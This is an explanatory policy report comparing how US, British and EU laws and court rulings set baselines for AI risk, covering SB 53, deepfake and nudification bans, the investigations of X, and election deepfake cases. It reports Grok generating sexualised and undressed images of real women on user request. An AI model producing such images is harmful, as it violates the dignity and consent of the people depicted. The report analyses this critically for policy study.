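In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani had also co-written the paper that proposed the six steps for assessing marginal risk. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the group's aim as "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety and innovation.

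Like NTIA, the California group thought the evidence was incomplete, but it wanted companies to do more to fill the gaps. It favoured public disclosure of safety practices, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. A law of this kind is useful under almost any baseline, because it can be justified without assuming that the added risk is high or low, and the information it produces would help to determine which is true.

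The state adopted much of this approach in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. A company can therefore defend itself by pointing to a website but not to a rival's chatbot, which keeps the baseline from rising with every new model.

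The exclusion's weakness is that it depends on whether information is available, not whether people can use it. In the trials of novices doing biology, the internet group had access to most of what they needed and usually failed anyway. A model that finds the right page among many wrong ones might add a good deal of risk while giving only public information. The exclusion would probably not cover advice on why someone's own experiment failed, because no website contains that advice.

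### Publishing a fake

The US, Britain and the EU have chosen different targets for laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Congress targeted publication with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. It covers fakes made with AI or any other technology, including Photoshop.

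The act treats AI fakes as one more way to commit an existing wrong. Its implied baseline is a fake that its maker never shares, which it does not punish. This suits cases where the harm comes from other people seeing the fake, but the act does nothing about a classmate who makes such pictures and keeps them. It also covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture and that show nudity or sexual conduct. Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 showed women in bikinis and would not meet the nudity or sexual conduct condition.

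Platforms have to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. British rules now set the same limit, while EU law has no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Two days is fast compared with the three weeks in which X removed none of the images that researchers had reported as nudity, but it can still be slow for the victim. Suppose that a picture reaches half of its remaining future viewers every twelve hours. After 48 hours, 15 in 16 of the people who had yet to see it when the clock started will have done so, and the clock starts only when the victim has found the picture and complained.

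### Making a fake

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The second offence fits requests on the 4chan board where people post a photo and ask strangers to sexualise it. As in the US, the law applies regardless of the tool used.

The baseline for these offences is that no fake of the woman exists, and the law treats making the picture as a wrong to her even if nobody else sees it. The offences also cover a little more than the American one, because British law counts a person covered only by underwear as being in an intimate state.

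A victim may never learn of a picture that its maker kept private, and the police can't investigate a picture that nobody reports. That is one reason to regulate the tools as well. Digital Watch reported that the British government was legislating against nudification tools, and that it also wanted flagged images removed from every platform and kept off by automatic matching.

### The wording of the EU ban

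The EU chose to target the tool. Spain proposed adding nudifying systems to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and Belgium supported this because it wanted protection before any harm occurs (Council of the EU, 2026). Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the change, told Euronews that people had seen a gap in the law on deepfakes.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The new Article 5(1)(ba), in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and ...". Point (bb) contains a parallel ban for child sexual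 abuse material.

A further paragraph, 1a, limits what this means for companies that supply AI systems. They break the rule in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

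Nudifying websites fall under the first case, and a general image generator without proper filters falls under the second. The test doesn't consider what users could have done with other tools, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its rivals are just as bad. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The products with the best safeguards therefore set the standard, whereas OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks let a company's safeguards depend partly on how weak its competitors' safeguards are.

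The phrase about technical modification matters most for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a general model and fine-tunes it to undress a particular woman has probably modified it significantly. If so, the person who offers the altered version to others is responsible under the second case, and the original developer is not. Under the preamble, what a company should do about people who get around its safeguards also depends partly on how it released the model, including whether the release was open source.

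The ban has surprising gaps. Its preamble excludes realistic, partially nude pictures in which the intimate parts are not revealed. "Put her in a bikini" was one of the standard requests during the Grok episode, so a law passed within months of it does not cover a large part of what Grok's users did. The ban also does not apply to most people who use nudifying websites. It covers those who use a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Punishing them is left to criminal law, including a 2024 EU directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise the making and publishing of such fakes.

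Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum is the higher of the two figures for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudifying website with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. The maximum fine is much larger for a company the size of xAI, although xAI can more easily show that it has safeguards.

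### The investigations of X

Regulators began using platform laws to investigate the Grok pictures long before the new ban applied. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases a court could order internet providers to block the site.

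The case was still open when Ofcom last updated it, on 14 October. By then, Ofcom had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, at least for the moment. It had found that some unverified accounts could get past X's age checks, but X fixed this problem, which was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom kept the part about illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

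The baseline in these duties is the platform's own service. The Online Safety Act requires a company to assess the effect of a significant change before making it, so X had to compare its service with what it had been a month earlier, not with other websites. The editing feature plainly added risk by that measure. Whether users could have digitally undressed the same women elsewhere does not affect whether X did the assessment, although it might affect how serious Ofcom considers the failure.

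Whether the British law covers a picture depends on where it appears. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that on 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornographic material. The same fake could count against the company when Grok posted it in a public reply on X, but might fall outside the law when a user made it in a private chat. The law, like the American one, treats publication as the source of the harm, but British ministers have since decided that chatbots should be covered.

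The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which also requires the largest platforms to assess risky features before launching them. The case was still unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the Act should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. There is a case for both. The Act can cover the bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out, because it addresses broader risks such as gender-based violence. But its strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, so it does little about small nudifying websites.

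### Election deepfakes in court

More than two dozen American states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws require labels on the deepfakes or ban them for a period before an election. Governor Newsom signed two such laws in California in September 2024, and they led to the clearest judicial argument about baselines so far.

One law, AB 2839, banned the malicious distribution of deceptive election media, which it defined as digitally created or altered material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Satire needed a prominent label. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued the state.

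California's baseline was a campaign without convincing fakes, but John Mendez, the federal judge, used the older ways of mocking and lying about politicians. He compared online posts and videos with the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of earlier times, and noted that people already had remedies in defamation and privacy law. In October 2024 he blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck down both that law and AB 2655. The ruling on AB 2655 needed no baseline because it rested on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

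The judge's baseline follows from American free speech law. In a 2012 case about a man who had lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose its protection just because it is false. A state that restricts political speech has to show that no less restrictive measure would work. This is in effect a marginal test, because the state must show what its ban achieves beyond what replies, fact-checks and lawsuits would achieve without it.

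The evidence supports Mendez's argument about a single fake better than California's. Barari and his colleagues found that people believed an invented scandal about as often in text as in a deepfake video. The liar's dividend would have been a stronger argument for California. If convincing fakes let politicians deny real footage as easily as they deny a written report, voters can no longer rely on footage as evidence, a loss that cartoons and newspaper lies never caused. But banning fakes before an election would be an indirect way to protect trust in real footage, and nobody has measured whether the state laws help.

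Not every challenge has reached this question. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law, mainly because one plaintiff had waited too long to sue and the other, Kohls, made labelled parodies that the law didn't cover.

Laws that don't depend on the technology used have been easier to apply. The fine over the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire was for disguising the number they came from, which would still have been illegal if a human impersonator had read the message. The Federal Communications Commission also ruled in February 2024 that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls.

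The same contrast explains why sexual deepfake laws look safer in American courts than election deepfake laws. Almost every state had already made it a crime to publish real intimate pictures without consent, and several state supreme courts had upheld those laws. When judges compare AI fakes with their older equivalents, sexual deepfakes resemble something states could already punish, while election deepfakes resemble speech that is usually protected.

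### The policies side by side

The table gives the baseline that each policy implies and a rule that another baseline would support.

| Policy | Baseline it implies | Rule that follows | Rule under another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice on open weights | Closed models and existing technology | Monitor, don't restrict | With the tools of 2023 as the baseline: limits on dangerous models, open or closed |
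| California's SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | Risk from repeating public information doesn't count | With what a novice manages unaided: it counts if the model makes the information usable |
| Take It Down Act | A fake that nobody publishes | Punish publication, remove within 48 hours | With no fake at all: punish making it too |
| British offences of making and requesting fakes | No fake of the victim | Punish the maker, whatever the tool | With an unpublished fake: punish only sharing |
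| EU ban on nudifying systems | A market without unguarded AI systems | Ban the system or require safeguards | With Photoshop or open models still available: punish the act and leave the tool alone |
| Platform duties in Britain and the EU | The platform before it added the feature | Assess and reduce the risk before launch | With rival platforms: no duty if others offer the same |
| California's election laws | A campaign without convincing fakes | Ban or label the fakes | With older political lies, as the court reasoned: rely on replies and defamation law |

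Several of the alternatives are worse than the actual rules. For example, a rule that compared a platform with its rivals would excuse any two platforms that offered the same feature.

### Acts or tools

In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and other researchers made an early case for regulating acts in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They argued that the evidence of marginal risk from open models was limited and that some rules would work better further downstream. For disinformation, the hard part is reaching people, so the social networks that spread it are a better target for regulation than the models that write it. They also warned that holding developers liable for what others do with their models would hurt open developers most, since they can't control use after release.

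A law against harmful acts has other advantages. It covers Photoshop and whatever replaces today's generators, and it leaves biologists, artists and satirists free to use the same tools. It also puts the blame on the person who decided to do harm.

Punishing the act is hard when there are many offenders, because the police must find each one, and a generator can create more offenders than they can find. In the invented example of the image generators, 500 people committed the act when the app was the best tool available, and 2,000 did once the generator appeared. Police able to investigate 100 cases would reach one offender in five before the generator and one in twenty after. Rules about the tool have to be enforced against only a few defendants.

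A law can also prevent more misuse than any single company can, because it can apply to every company. In that example, one company's withdrawal removed at most 1,000 fakes, whereas a ban on both generators would remove 9,000. The right baseline for judging such a law is therefore a market in which no company offers the product, provided the state can enforce the ban.

The two sides are closer than they look, because "tool" can mean a model, an application built on it or a platform that carries the results. HAI's researchers wanted to leave the model alone and intervene downstream. The EU ban falls mainly on nudifying websites, which are downstream of the models they run on and have hardly any legitimate use. Shultz and colleagues want duties for the app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars that these websites depend on, which are also downstream. The two sides still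 disagree about general-purpose open models that can undress people in images with little modification to the model, where the ban requires precautions from the developer that HAI's researchers might consider too burdensome.

### Whether bans reduce use or move it

There is little evidence about the effects of these laws, partly because most are new. The House passed the Take It Down Act a week before MrDeepfakes closed. Posts that then appeared on other sites suggest that committed offenders moved there. The vote and the closure came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

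App store rules had a clear but narrow effect. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically for creating nudes in Apple's or Google's stores, and concluded that the companies had apparently succeeded in banning them. But nudifying websites were still easy to find, because the first results of a Google search included pages that listed and promoted them. Some people who would have installed an app presumably never looked for a website, though the study could not count them.

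Similarly, AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and sued a company that had advertised nudification tools, yet the problem remained widespread. In December 2026 Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the websites.

Seizing a website doesn't remove all trace of it either. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and 26 members still turned up in search results for domains that no longer worked. (Their headline finding, that deepfake pornography affects one in six women members, needs care. It includes women whose names appeared on pages advertising nudifying tools, or in search records with no picture behind them. They found live manipulated images of eight women, about 3% of the women in the Parliament.)

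The EU ban has only just taken effect. On its first day, Mantzarlis and a co-author tested the ten most-visited nudifying websites, and nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth, which seemed to be gone, was governed by Estonian law, and that the Commission had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. It also cites the same count from Agora, but this does not independently confirm the result, because Benjamin Shultz worked on both Mantzarlis's article and Agora's earlier brief.

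Most of the remaining websites asked users to tick a box saying they had consent. The testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid using a real one. No site rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude for free. The test shows how little effort the sites require, but not that they broke the law, which covers only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real pictures that people have donated.

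Closing one of the ten sites would probably reduce use only slightly. If the sites were equally popular and 90% of a closed site's visitors moved to another, total use would fall by 1%. Closing all ten would reduce it more, because people would have to find smaller sites or run a model themselves, and the casual users who made up most of the offenders in the Grok data are the least likely to do either.

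The traffic figures make it possible to test the ban's effect. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If EU visits fell to 3 million by the spring while visits from elsewhere stayed at about 32 million, the ban would be the likely cause, because a general loss of interest would have reduced both. Researchers would have to allow for people in the EU who disguise their location, since their visits would be counted as coming from elsewhere. They would also need to track smaller sites, and they would miss anyone who had switched to an open model at home.

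Website visits are also a poor measure of harm on social networks, where researchers depend on the companies for data. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Without X's help, Fontana and colleagues had to count the intimate images Grok generated themselves, and they had no earlier figure to compare theirs with.
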